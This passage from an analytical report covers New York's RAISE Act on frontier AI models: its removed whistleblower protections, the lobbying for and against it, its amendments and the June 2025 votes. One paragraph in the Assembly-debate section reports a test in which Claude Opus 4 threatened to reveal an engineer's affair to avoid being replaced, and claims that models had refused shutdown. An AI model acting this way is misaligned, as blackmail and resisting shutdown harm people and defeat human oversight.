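MultiState's quotation does not specify a section of the Labor Law, but the closest match is section 740, which bans retaliation against whistleblowers in any industry (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

A few years earlier, section 740 would have been a poor substitute. It generally protected a disclosure only if the employer was breaking the law and the violation endangered the public, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law with Sweeping Amendments*. The current version took effect on 26 January 2022, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. It protects employees who report either something they reasonably believe is illegal or something they reasonably believe is "a substantial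 and specific danger to the public health or safety". Philip Berkowitz, an employment lawyer, reads the law the same way in SHRM's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Law*.

JD Supra's *Employers Beware* explains that the law also protects an employee who reports a suspected violation and turns out to be wrong, as long as the belief was reasonable. This standard is close to the RAISE Act's "reasonable cause to believe".

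Bores was right on the most important point. If a researcher in Manhattan told the attorney general that her company's new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, section 740 would protect her even if releasing the model was legal.

| | Removed section | Labor Law section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees and corporate officers; no mention of former employees | People paid to work under the employer's direction, including former employees |
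| Outsiders | Contractors, including firms, and unpaid advisors who work on the risk of critical harm | Individual contractors who are not themselves employers |
| Protected concern | Unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | Violation of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Protected recipients | The developer or the attorney general | A supervisor or almost any public body |
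| Telling the employer first | Not required | Required before going to a public body, with exceptions |
| Refusing to take part | Not covered | Covered |
| Ban on preventing disclosure | Yes | Not explicit |
| What an employee can win in court | Temporary or preliminary injunction | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and sometimes punitive damages |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | Up to $10,000 |

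### Where the Labor Law was stronger

Section 740 gives a fired employee much more than the removed section would have. Suppose a company fires an engineer earning $300,000 a year for warning the attorney general, and the engineer is out of work for eight months. The removed section would have set a penalty of at most $10,000, and only if the attorney general sued. Under section 740, the engineer has two years to sue, can ask for a jury, and can seek the old job back and the $200,000 in lost pay. The court can add punitive damages if the company acted willfully or maliciously. However, it can also order an employee who brings a baseless suit to pay the employer's legal fees.

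Section 740 also protects disclosures to many more officials than the A-print did, including members of Congress, state legislators, regulators and the police. The A-print required companies to report safety incidents to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, but it protected employees only if they went to the attorney general or their own company. An employee who told the division about an incident that the company had hidden would have had to rely on section 740 anyway.

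The removed section protected only disclosures, while section 740 also protects people who refuse to take part in a dangerous or illegal activity, such as an engineer who won't help launch a model.

The Labor Law can also cover smaller disasters. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), an article by two researchers at the think tank LawAI, describes a hypothetical company that releases a model despite learning that it can carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. That amount is far below the RAISE Act's $1 billion threshold, so the removed section would have protected an employee's warning only if the attacks could also kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Section 740 of the Labor Law has no such minimum, and crippled infrastructure could well be a danger to public safety.

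### What the removed section added

The clearest loss was the ban on preventing employees from making disclosures. Section 740 prohibits retaliation, including threats, but it does not explicitly prohibit contracts that require employees to keep quiet. Bullock and Arnold recalled that in 2024 OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold wrote that a court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still silence people.

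The removed section would have let the attorney general seek an order against an agreement of this kind, to the extent that it stopped employees from telling the state about a critical risk. The removed section would not have helped employees speak to journalists, and section 740 doesn't either. The removed section also didn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it would have protected someone who had already left.

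Outside testers lost protection too. If an employee of a testing company told the attorney general that a client's model was dangerous, the removed section would have forbidden the company to fire the employee to keep the client. Section 740 fits this case less well, because it protects reports about an activity "of the employer", and here the danger comes from the employer's client. Section 740 also would not protect the testing company itself if the developer dropped it, because it covers only individual contractors. The removed section counted a firm doing this work as an "employee".

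The two laws also cover different dangers. An AI agent that could steal a billion dollars would pose a risk of critical harm, but not obviously a danger to "public health or safety". Similarly, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic might be an "unreasonable" risk, as the removed section put it, without being a "substantial and specific" danger.

The B-print filled part of this gap by making it illegal to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, since section 740 protects reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reasonably believed that a company had deployed such a model could therefore have reported a violation of the RAISE Act, even if the only likely damage was financial. Protection was less certain for warnings before release, when they would be most useful, because the company might not yet have violated any law.

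Hochul's 2026 amendments removed the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, as Cooley explains, and with it much of this support for Bores's argument. An employee can still report a company for failing to meet its remaining duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but can no longer report the release of such a model as a violation of the act.

The requirement to tell the employer first probably matters less. Section 740 requires employees to make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. It makes exceptions when there is an imminent and serious danger, when evidence is likely to be destroyed, and when the supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception would cover many disputes over whether to release a model.

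The largest difference may have been geographic. Most of the companies the bill covered are headquartered in California. Section 740 lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where the employee lives or where the company has its principal place of business. None of those is in New York for a researcher who lives in San Francisco and works there for a local company. The A-print limited the act to models with a link to New York but placed no such limit on employees, so the researcher might have had a claim if the company offered its model to New Yorkers. A court could have refused to apply a New York employment rule to a California office. But the protection would have been valuable, because California's general whistleblower law, which Bullock and Arnold called the most important one for staff at frontier AI companies, covered only reports of illegal conduct.

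### Why remove a partly redundant section?

Bores's reason makes the cut easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why he and Gounardes made it in June. Section 740 had been in its current form for more than three years. The March bill shared some of its wording, including the instruction to post notices in "well-lighted places customarily frequented by employees", so the drafters had either consulted section 740 or used the same standard language. In May, when the bill overlapped with section 740 in the same way, Bores still called the protections core to the bill.

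Overlap is also a weak reason to delete a protection, since a company that already obeys the Labor Law would have had little extra to do. Bullock and Arnold argued that whistleblower protections generally burden companies very little. They described Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as innovation-focused and libertarian-minded, and noted that he had reacted favorably to the protections in California's SB 53. Companies may still have objected to the New York version in private.

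Most likely, the sponsors were looking for provisions to give up, and the employee protections were easier to give up than most because the Labor Law would still provide much of the same protection. The audit had no comparable substitute.

### What whistleblower advocates said

Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) appeared four weeks before the protections were removed. It described them as an advance for employees of certain AI developers in New York and noted that the bill never used the word "whistleblower". It also reported that advocates thought a federal law was necessary and that the National Whistleblower Center was asking Congress for one.

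Those efforts centered on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill. In a letter of 10 June, the day after the B-print came out, more than 20 groups urged Congress to pass it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among the signers, along with Encode, which also backed the RAISE Act.

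The federal bill would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, the phrase used in section 740, and would make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold supported the narrower wording because it would keep disgruntled employees from giving trade secrets to competitors with impunity, though they accepted that it would probably exclude fears of highly speculative harms. By that standard, New York's existing law already had the right test for danger and mainly lacked the rule on contracts.

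A reader commenting on *RTFB*, the newsletter version of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the bill, called the cut "a shame" and thought the deleted section was arguably better written than the federal bill. Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill as passed and did not discuss the cut in the post.

### California's protections

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than four months after New York's sponsors dropped their section on employee protections. According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law bans retaliation for protected disclosures and any rule, policy or contract that prevents them. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a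 "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, which no print of the RAISE Act required. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees.

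Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protections as one of the remaining differences between the two laws. This is accurate for the acts themselves, but it makes New York employees look less protected than they are. SB 53's protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A salesperson in New York who discovered colleagues had faked a safety test could use section 740, while a salesperson in California would probably have to rely on that state's general whistleblower law.

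## Supporters, opponents and their arguments

Organized opposition to the RAISE Act came late. Trade groups and think tanks sent the first joint letter against it on 12 May 2025, more than two months after the bill became public. Most other opponents who spoke up before the vote did so in the last two weeks. The leading AI companies said almost nothing about the bill in their own names.

### The campaign against the bill

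The tech trade groups CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress were among the signers of the 12 May letter. Investors in New York startups sent the next letter on 29 May, the day an Assembly committee first approved the bill. According to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), one firm and thirty people signed it, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. The signers praised the bill's aim and asked legislative leaders to reconsider its "auditing and liability provisions". On 3 June CCIA asked the Assembly to hold the bill for the rest of the session without a vote.

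The best-funded known opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms that included Andreessen Horowitz. It sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, and planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In the memo, the network warned that teachers and domestic violence support providers could face legal trouble for using AI. That warning could at most have applied to the other two bills, because the RAISE Act put no duties on people who merely used AI. The network's petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, also treats the three bills together and calls their definitions of "critical harm" vague.

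The sponsors first responded by criticizing the people behind the memo. Bores told City & State that he would not take advice from Andreessen Horowitz because it had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over a man's death on the subway. Gounardes said the biggest spenders had also funded Donald Trump's campaign.

The network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, according to state disclosures reviewed by Transformer. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, covered online petitions and recruiting local supporters. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising from the beginning of June. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act, which cost almost $60,000, began in late June, and its Facebook ads ran until early August. Much of the advertising therefore ran after the legislature had voted and was aimed at the governor.

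The AI Alliance sent its letter on 10 June, two days before the vote. On 17 June CCIA (2025) and Hedger, writing for NetChoice, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The next day Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's tech industry, said the bill would squander New York's position as a leader in AI. By August Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator were backing a lobbying "blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

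### What the AI companies said

Anthropic had no official position when the legislature voted. *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a May opinion piece by Bores and Gounardes, had quoted the company's earlier warning that "urgency may demand" rules from individual states. But on 13 June, the day after the vote, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill on X. He called some key definitions unclear and said the bill was a "real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. He also worried that the 72-hour deadline would lead to needless reports and that companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations.

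TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* quotes Gounardes as saying that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Bores replied that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. The final text supported his point, since the sponsors had added a requirement that fines reflect severity. Clark's objection to the definitions, particularly that of a safety incident, was stronger.

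OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when TechCrunch asked them about the bill after the vote, and The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols* found no public comment from any of them. Meta, IBM and Oracle belonged to the AI Alliance, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Membership connects Meta to the trade group's letter of 10 June, though the letter may not reflect every member's views.

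In December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. This spending shows that the companies were interested in such bills, but not which clauses they wanted to change.

### The supporters

The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. The day after the vote, Zeff (2025) named both as advocates in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, told Andrews that the legislature had chosen to act before harm occurred, which policymakers had not done with social media.

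Bores told Tech Brew in the fall that some venture capital firms and New York startups also supported the bill, but he didn't name them. Other endorsements came after the bill passed. Accountable Tech (2025), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, praised the vote and said youth activists from across the country had also supported the bill. In November, Wayne Spence, the leader of a public employees' union, and Bores wrote in favor of it in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025).

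In May, the sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. They also cited the International AI Safety Report, which said that raters preferred one model's plans for biological weapons to those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. Someone with a good written plan still needs materials and laboratory skill to make a weapon, so the 72% figure is stronger evidence for a duty to test models than for a claim that disaster is near.

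The sponsors also made the bill sound narrower than it was. They wrote that it applied only to companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on advanced systems. The threshold was $100 million in total, not per year.

On 9 June, three days before the vote, Shelter (2025) reported in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* that only 8% of voters polled opposed the bill. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, had interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. Support was 87% among Democrats and 82% among Republicans, and 64% of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill. Shelter had long worked for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, so Assembly Democrats were an obvious audience for the poll.

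The article is labeled "sponsored content" without naming a sponsor, and Shelter did not print the question. Few voters could have known the bill well, so the wording matters a great deal. The overall figure of 84% also looks odd next to support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. Those figures average to 84% only if Hispanic voters made up more than half of the three groups, or if voters outside them were much less favorable. The poll is decent evidence that testing AI for catastrophic risks was popular in both parties, but it can't show that voters wanted this particular text, which still included the audit and employee protections when they answered.

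### Can developers foresee every use?

The AI Alliance argued that developers would have to plan for "an indefinite range of downstream uses", an impossible task for a model that can help with almost anything. But the bill covered only mass harm caused through certain weapons or through crimes a model committed largely by itself, so developers did not have to foresee plagiarism, bad legal advice or ordinary fraud. The final version also counted misuse against a developer only if it was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

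Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) made a different version of the argument in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He wrote that the real danger lies in access to the materials for weapons. He also argued that training a model to behave well does little to stop malicious users, and that companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model. That is a good reason not to prescribe one kind of safeguard, but the bill didn't do so, and a company could have described its filters and monitoring in its protocol. The argument is harder to answer for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters.

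In August 2025 the sponsors replied to the claim that compliance was impossible. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's AI code of practice. This suggests that the companies considered rules of this general kind workable, though it doesn't settle how a New York court would have read the word "foreseeable".

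### Would paperwork displace safety work?

The AI Alliance called the safety protocol "layers of busy work" that would distract companies from finding and reducing risks. Rinehart gave several leading AI models the bill and asked them to estimate the hours needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

Even the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for these companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, it comes to $562,000, a little over half of 1% of the $100 million in computing costs that brought a company under the bill. Rinehart himself described the first-year work as about one full-time employee, the figure Bores cited in the Assembly debate.

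The estimate may also be too high for the bill that passed. Rinehart published it on 11 June, but he still listed audits and employee protections, which the sponsors had deleted two days earlier, and penalties based on compute cost, which they had dropped before that. If the AI models were given the same old text, their estimates included work that the bill no longer required. Their answers were guesses in any case, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the true cost was unpredictable.

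The Alliance's complaint about unclear standards was stronger. A cautious lawyer who doesn't know what an "appropriate" safeguard is may ask engineers for far more documents than a court would require.

### Would the bill burden startups?

Almost every opponent said so. According to the 29 May letter, New York City had over 2,000 AI startups, and the city's AI companies had received more than $27 billion of investment since 2019. That averages about $13.5 million per startup over six years to cover all expenses. To count as a large developer, a company had to spend more than $100 million on computing for frontier models alone.

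The sponsors wrote that the bill imposed "no burden on any academic or startup". This was true for nearly all of New York's startups but slightly overstated, because some had far more money than the average. The trade groups' letter mentioned 35 "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more, that had raised over $17 billion, so a few could have paid for a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, a likely large developer, is also a startup by most definitions.

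The American Innovators Network later made a more detailed argument in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, part of its campaign for a veto. It says that spending counted toward the $100 million adds up over a company's life and includes all its research, so "every startup will eventually be covered". Spending did accumulate, but only spending on frontier models counted, and the final print counted only final training runs. A startup that spent $10 million a year on smaller models for 15 years would spend $150 million and still have no duties.

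The network also pointed to the $5 million minimum for distilled models. But a startup that only made distilled models at $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to pass the $100 million threshold. The network also predicted that more efficient training would bring more small companies over the threshold. Efficiency would have the opposite effect, because fewer companies need to spend $100 million if a given model costs less to train.

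The AI Alliance argued that efficient models were already competing with the largest ones, so a computing threshold was a poor measure of risk and the bill was obsolete before the vote. The distillation clause only partly addressed this serious objection to the bill's design, because it did not cover powerful models trained cheaply from scratch. The objection also means that the bill risked covering too few companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would soon cover them all.

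### Open models, and models withheld from New York

Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build their products on open models that larger companies give away, and the AI Alliance warned that legal risk would make those companies stop. It called the bill a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. The investors warned that individual developers and small teams would not be able to release open models.

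Like the general claim about startups, the investors' claim fails because an individual developer does not spend $100 million on computing. The Alliance's claim about large companies is more plausible. No version of the bill banned open release, but the risk of a lawsuit might have made a company more cautious about it. By the usual estimates, no openly released model had passed 10^26 operations by June 2025, so startups could have kept using existing ones. They would have lost out only if companies later decided not to release more powerful models openly.

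The Alliance also predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them. This was most credible for open models, because a company that gives its model away earns nothing directly from New York users and would lose much less revenue by excluding them. A paid service such as ChatGPT was unlikely to do so, since its provider would give up revenue from one of the country's largest state economies to avoid perhaps half a million dollars of compliance work a year. Even for open models, a license term cannot physically stop a New Yorker from downloading the files.

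Some opponents also claimed that AI developers would leave the state. In response, Bores pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms and wrote that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". A company that moved to New Jersey but kept its New York customers would still have had the same duties.

### Congress and the ten-year moratorium

While New York debated the bill, Congress was considering a proposal that could have blocked it. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce added a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation to the federal budget bill. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, published on 12 May, the day of the trade groups' letter to Albany, Gounardes and Bores (2025) warned of a "10-year regulatory vacuum". They argued that nobody can declare such a fast-changing technology safe and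 then leave it alone for a decade. Three days later New York elected officials sent the Speaker of the House a joint letter opposing the moratorium, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium* (Gonzalez, 2025).

Senator Ted Cruz then worked to include a moratorium in the Senate's version of the budget bill. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* welcomed the effort and said that startups could not comply with 50 different sets of rules. According to Transformer, the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were also pushing for the moratorium. The moratorium was still undecided when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, so legislators knew that Congress might soon make the act unenforceable. The Senate voted to remove the moratorium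 at the beginning of July, according to a 1 July statement from Accountable Tech.

The sponsors accepted much of the argument for national rules. Bores told Tech Brew that having 50 permanent sets of rules would be bad and that he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he said Congress had passed only 27 laws in 2023, while New York had passed 774 and regularly revised its laws. He expected states to try out rules that a federal law could later adopt.

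The bill counts show that New York's legislature was more likely than Congress to act soon. They don't prove that it legislates well, since many state laws concern small local matters. Opponents who wanted Congress to take the lead would have had a stronger case if the proposal before Congress had replaced state rules with federal safety duties. Instead, the proposed moratorium would have blocked state rules whether or not Congress ever wrote its own.

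### Was the bill rushed?

After the vote, the Chamber of Progress called the bill "rushed", and critics complained that it had not had a public hearing. Transformer replied that it had first covered the bill in January. The bill's original version had been public for 99 days when both houses voted. New York does not require a public hearing before a bill passes, and most bills there never get one.

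The final text was public for three days, in a week when legislators were also dealing with hundreds of other bills. Both houses gave final approval to 563 bills in roughly the last week of the session, according to City & State's *Heading home, here’s what lawmakers got done in the last legislative week* (2025). Even people who followed AI policy professionally lost track of the changes. Rinehart's article described clauses that had been deleted, and on 17 June CCIA still objected that the bill would eliminate developers' legal protections, eight days after the sponsors had removed the clause on liability waivers. A hearing on the last amendments would at least have produced a public explanation of them.

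### Which requests match the amendments

Several amendments came after public requests for similar changes. The AI Alliance, Rinehart and Clark published their criticisms after the bill's last reprint, so those statements could not have influenced its text.

| Amendment | First appeared | Earlier public request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fines in place of percentages | A-print | Trade groups, 12 May |
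| Limit to models with a link to New York | A-print | Trade groups, 12 May |
| Audit removed | B-print | Trade groups, 12 May; investors, 29 May |
| Harder test for misuse by other people | B-print | Trade groups, 12 May; CCIA, 3 June |
| Ban on liability waivers removed | B-print | CCIA, 3 June |
| Early safety plan for newcomers removed | B-print | Only general complaints about startups |
| Only final training runs count toward cost | B-print | None found |
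| $5 million minimum for distilled models | B-print | None found |
| Clause on affiliated companies removed | B-print | None found |
| Employee protections removed | B-print | None found |
| Tests for loss of control added | A-print | None found |

The public record is clearest on the audit requirement. The trade groups named the yearly audits as a source of delay, but Bores was still defending audits in the podcast interview that came out eight days later. The investors then wrote, more specifically, that the supply of qualified AI auditors was "nascent at best" and that requiring audits would create bottlenecks and give power to an unproven industry. The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, deleted the requirement eleven days after that letter. They probably knew the argument, because the investors had sent copies to both of them, but neither has said that it changed his mind.

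Bores also received comments that nobody has published. He told Tech Brew that developers sent him more markups after the bill came out in March and before he amended it in May. The changes to the provisions on final training runs and distilled models look like the work of someone who knew how AI labs account for their computing. A lab may well have asked for them, but Bores had the technical background to write them himself. People who work on AI safety said the bill had also incorporated much of their feedback, which might explain the added tests for loss of control.

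Andreessen Horowitz's influence is harder to judge. According to Bores, California venture capital groups never marked up his drafts, so they probably did not write any of the bill's clauses. But their allies' campaign began before the final reprint and could still have made the sponsors more willing to make concessions. The removal of the employee protections is the most likely such concession, because none of the opponents' letters had asked for it.

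## The votes of 12 June 2025

Despite the late lobbying, the Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1, and the Assembly then passed it by a reported 119 to 22. The bill's sponsor was the only senator who spoke about it. In the Assembly, Bores answered questions for about an hour and a half, nearly all of them from Republicans.

### From committee to passage in the Senate

The Senate met at 1:38 p.m., according to its official transcript, *Regular Session* (2025). It discharged the RAISE Act from the Committee on Internet and Technology, where the bill had been since March, and moved it to Rules. The first committee's chair, Kristen Gonzalez, was one of the bill's sponsors, so her consent was probably easy to get.

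Michael Gianaris, the deputy majority leader, called a meeting of the Rules Committee in Room 332 while the rest of the Senate worked through its calendar. The committee's report covered about 90 bills, including tax exemptions and liquor licenses, so members can't have spent long on each one. PRIA gives the committee's vote on the RAISE Act as 20 to 0. The Senate accepted the whole report by voice vote and sent every bill directly to third reading. The RAISE Act became number 1889 on the calendar.

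When the Senate reached the bill, the secretary read out its number, its sponsor and part of its last section, and then called the roll. Any senator could have asked to "lay it aside", meaning hold it back for debate. The Republicans Anthony Palumbo and Andrew Lanza asked for this on several other bills that day, but nobody asked for it on this one.

The Senate transcript has no motion to accept a message of necessity before the roll call on the RAISE Act, so the Senate did not use one. It didn't need one, because the B-print of 9 June had already met the three-day rule. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* dates the B-print to 10 June, which would have made the vote a day early. That is probably the date the tracker copied the text, since the legislature's own list of actions has 9 June.

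### Gounardes's speech

Gounardes was the only senator to explain his vote during the roll call. He said he was talking about the most expensive technology, built with the most computing power, not about "your chatbots" or asking ChatGPT a question. The distinction was misleading because companies put their largest models into their chatbots, and under the bill, offering a chatbot that ran on a frontier model counted as deploying that model.

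His press statement that day, published on the New York State Senate's website, took the opposite approach. He asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with "no seatbelt or airbags". The comparison makes the bill sound like a consumer protection law for families, though it dealt only with large-scale disasters.

Gounardes also told the Senate that, in a New York Times article the week before, the head of Anthropic had asked the government to require safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". "And that's what we're doing with the RAISE Act today," he said.

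That was true of the safety plans. The bill did require safeguards but, unlike SB 1047, did not require a developer to be able to shut a model down. In the article, Dario Amodei had argued for a national transparency standard that would require companies to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, but he did not endorse New York's bill.

The speech overstated the danger too. Gounardes said that AI was "right now" fully capable of creating chemical and biological weapons. He and Bores had been more careful in their opinion piece a month earlier, citing OpenAI's finding that its latest model was only "on the cusp" of helping novices make such weapons. Gounardes also said that the bill, if enacted, would be the first law in the country to require such plans. That was a reasonable prediction in June, but California enacted SB 53 in September, before New York's governor had acted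 on the RAISE Act.

### The questions put to Bores

Bores's Assembly bill, A6453-B, moved from Codes to Ways and Means on 11 June and then to Rules on 12 June, which put it on the Assembly's calendar as number 656. After the Senate's bill arrived, the Assembly referred it to Ways and Means, substituted it for A6453-B and gave it the same place on the calendar, according to Open States. The referral was a formality because the identical text had already gone through the Assembly's committees. A week later, *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025) reported that the Assembly had voted before the Senate, but the substitution would have been impossible in that order.

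Jake Blumencranz, a Republican from Long Island, questioned the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If an AI system brought down a plane with 87 passengers, he said, that would not count as a critical harm, but a crash with 110 people on board would. Bores replied that existing law dealt with liability after a disaster. The bill was about which extreme cases developers had to plan for, he said, and the legislature "had to draw the line somewhere". Blumencranz concluded that the number was "a little arbitrary", and Bores more or less agreed that any number would be.

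The example is a weaker objection to the bill than it sounds. Developers had to plan in advance for the harm their models might cause, and a model that could bring down an aircraft with 87 people on board could presumably bring down a larger one, so the developer would have had to plan for that risk. The threshold would have mattered more after a crash, when the company had to decide whether to report it as a critical harm.

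Brian Maher, a Republican from the Hudson Valley, asked about ordinary software. Suppose somebody used an Excel spreadsheet to sort 500 companies by name, and the order put people from some ethnic groups at a disadvantage. Would the user be liable? Bores gave four reasons why not:

- The bill created no new private right of action.
- Sorting a list in Excel didn't meet the definition of artificial intelligence.
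- Excel was certainly not a frontier model.
- The bill had no clauses on bias or discrimination.

The first of these reasons depended on a sentence that had been in the bill for only three days. The other three would have held for every printed version of the bill, and any one of them was enough to rule out the spreadsheet. Bores added that bias and discrimination were real problems but "the subject of other legislation".

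Two Republicans asked about the role of the federal government. Daniel Norber worried that the bill would frighten people by suggesting that New York had to protect itself from biological warfare, and asked whether the state could rely on existing federal agencies. Bores called this a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies", which was Norber's own party. Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal solution would be better, and Bores said it would. She also asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York, and he said it would help by protecting companies from their own mistakes.

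Lester Chang, a Brooklyn Republican with some training in AI and computer security, doubted the danger existed. He could see AI changing the fashion industry and animation, "but I don't see deaths". He said large companies probably weren't doing anything nefarious, since they wanted to sell to consumers and businesses. The only threats he saw were scams and the theft of secrets and money.

Bores answered that he was more concerned about bioterrorism and was excited about what AI could do for computer defense. Chang's point about motives is a weak objection to this bill, which was mostly about what criminals might do with a model or what a model might do by itself. Even a well-meaning company can release a model that helps a terrorist. But the bill didn't cover most of the threats Chang did take seriously, such as scams.

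Michael Novakhov, another Brooklyn Republican, asked what problems the bill was trying to prevent. Bores again named bioterrorism, and also said that models sometimes refused to be shut down and had even blackmailed developers. He was probably referring to a test that Anthropic had described in May. In a fictional office, its Claude Opus 4 model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The example was still reasonable, because the bill required developers to describe how they tested whether a model might evade their control.

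Steve Otis, the Democrat who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, spoke in favor of the bill.

When members complained about the burden on companies, Bores repeatedly cited Rinehart's estimate of one full-time employee, which was an effective answer because it came from an opponent. He also pointed out that AI companies had asked for regulation, though only in general terms.

The debate probably changed few votes, since members usually decide how to vote before a bill reaches the floor, but it shows what worried the skeptics. Several of their questions were about whether the bill would cover ordinary software or everyday harms, and Bores could answer those just by pointing to its thresholds.

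### How the parties voted

The only senator to vote against the bill was Jeremy Cooney of Rochester, whom Open States lists as a member of the Democratic and Working Families parties. He gave no reason, though four bills later he explained his vote on school construction in Rochester.

The New York State Senate transcript doesn't give senators' parties, but another vote that day suggests how they split on the RAISE Act. A bill to lend money to the city of Dunkirk passed by 38 to 21, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Fifty-nine senators voted on each bill, and the New York State Senate (2025) lists the other four as excused on other bills from the same session. If the same 59 voted on the RAISE Act, 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans supported it.

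The reported Assembly total does not show how each party voted, but it does set limits. Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats, so at least 16 Republicans must have voted for the bill, even if every Democrat did. Fewer than half of the Republican members voted against it, even if they cast all 22 opposing votes.

The table includes the New York AI Act, a separate bill on discrimination by AI systems that the Senate passed earlier in the same session.

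| | RAISE Act, Senate | RAISE Act, Assembly | New York AI Act, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 58 | 119 | 50 |
| Against | 1 | 22 | 9 |
| No recorded vote | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Democrats for | 37 | At most 103 | 38 |
| Republicans for | 21 | At least 16 | 12 |
| Republicans against | 0 | At most 22 | 9 |

The bill had Republican sponsors in both houses. BillTrack50 lists 17 sponsors in the Senate, including the Republicans George Borrello and Palumbo. Jamaal Bailey, whom PRIA labels a Republican, is a Democrat. In the Assembly, BillTrack50's *NY A06453* lists 48 sponsors, including the Republicans Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Mike Tannousis. Bores called the bill bipartisan in a post that night, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo*, and the votes support that description.

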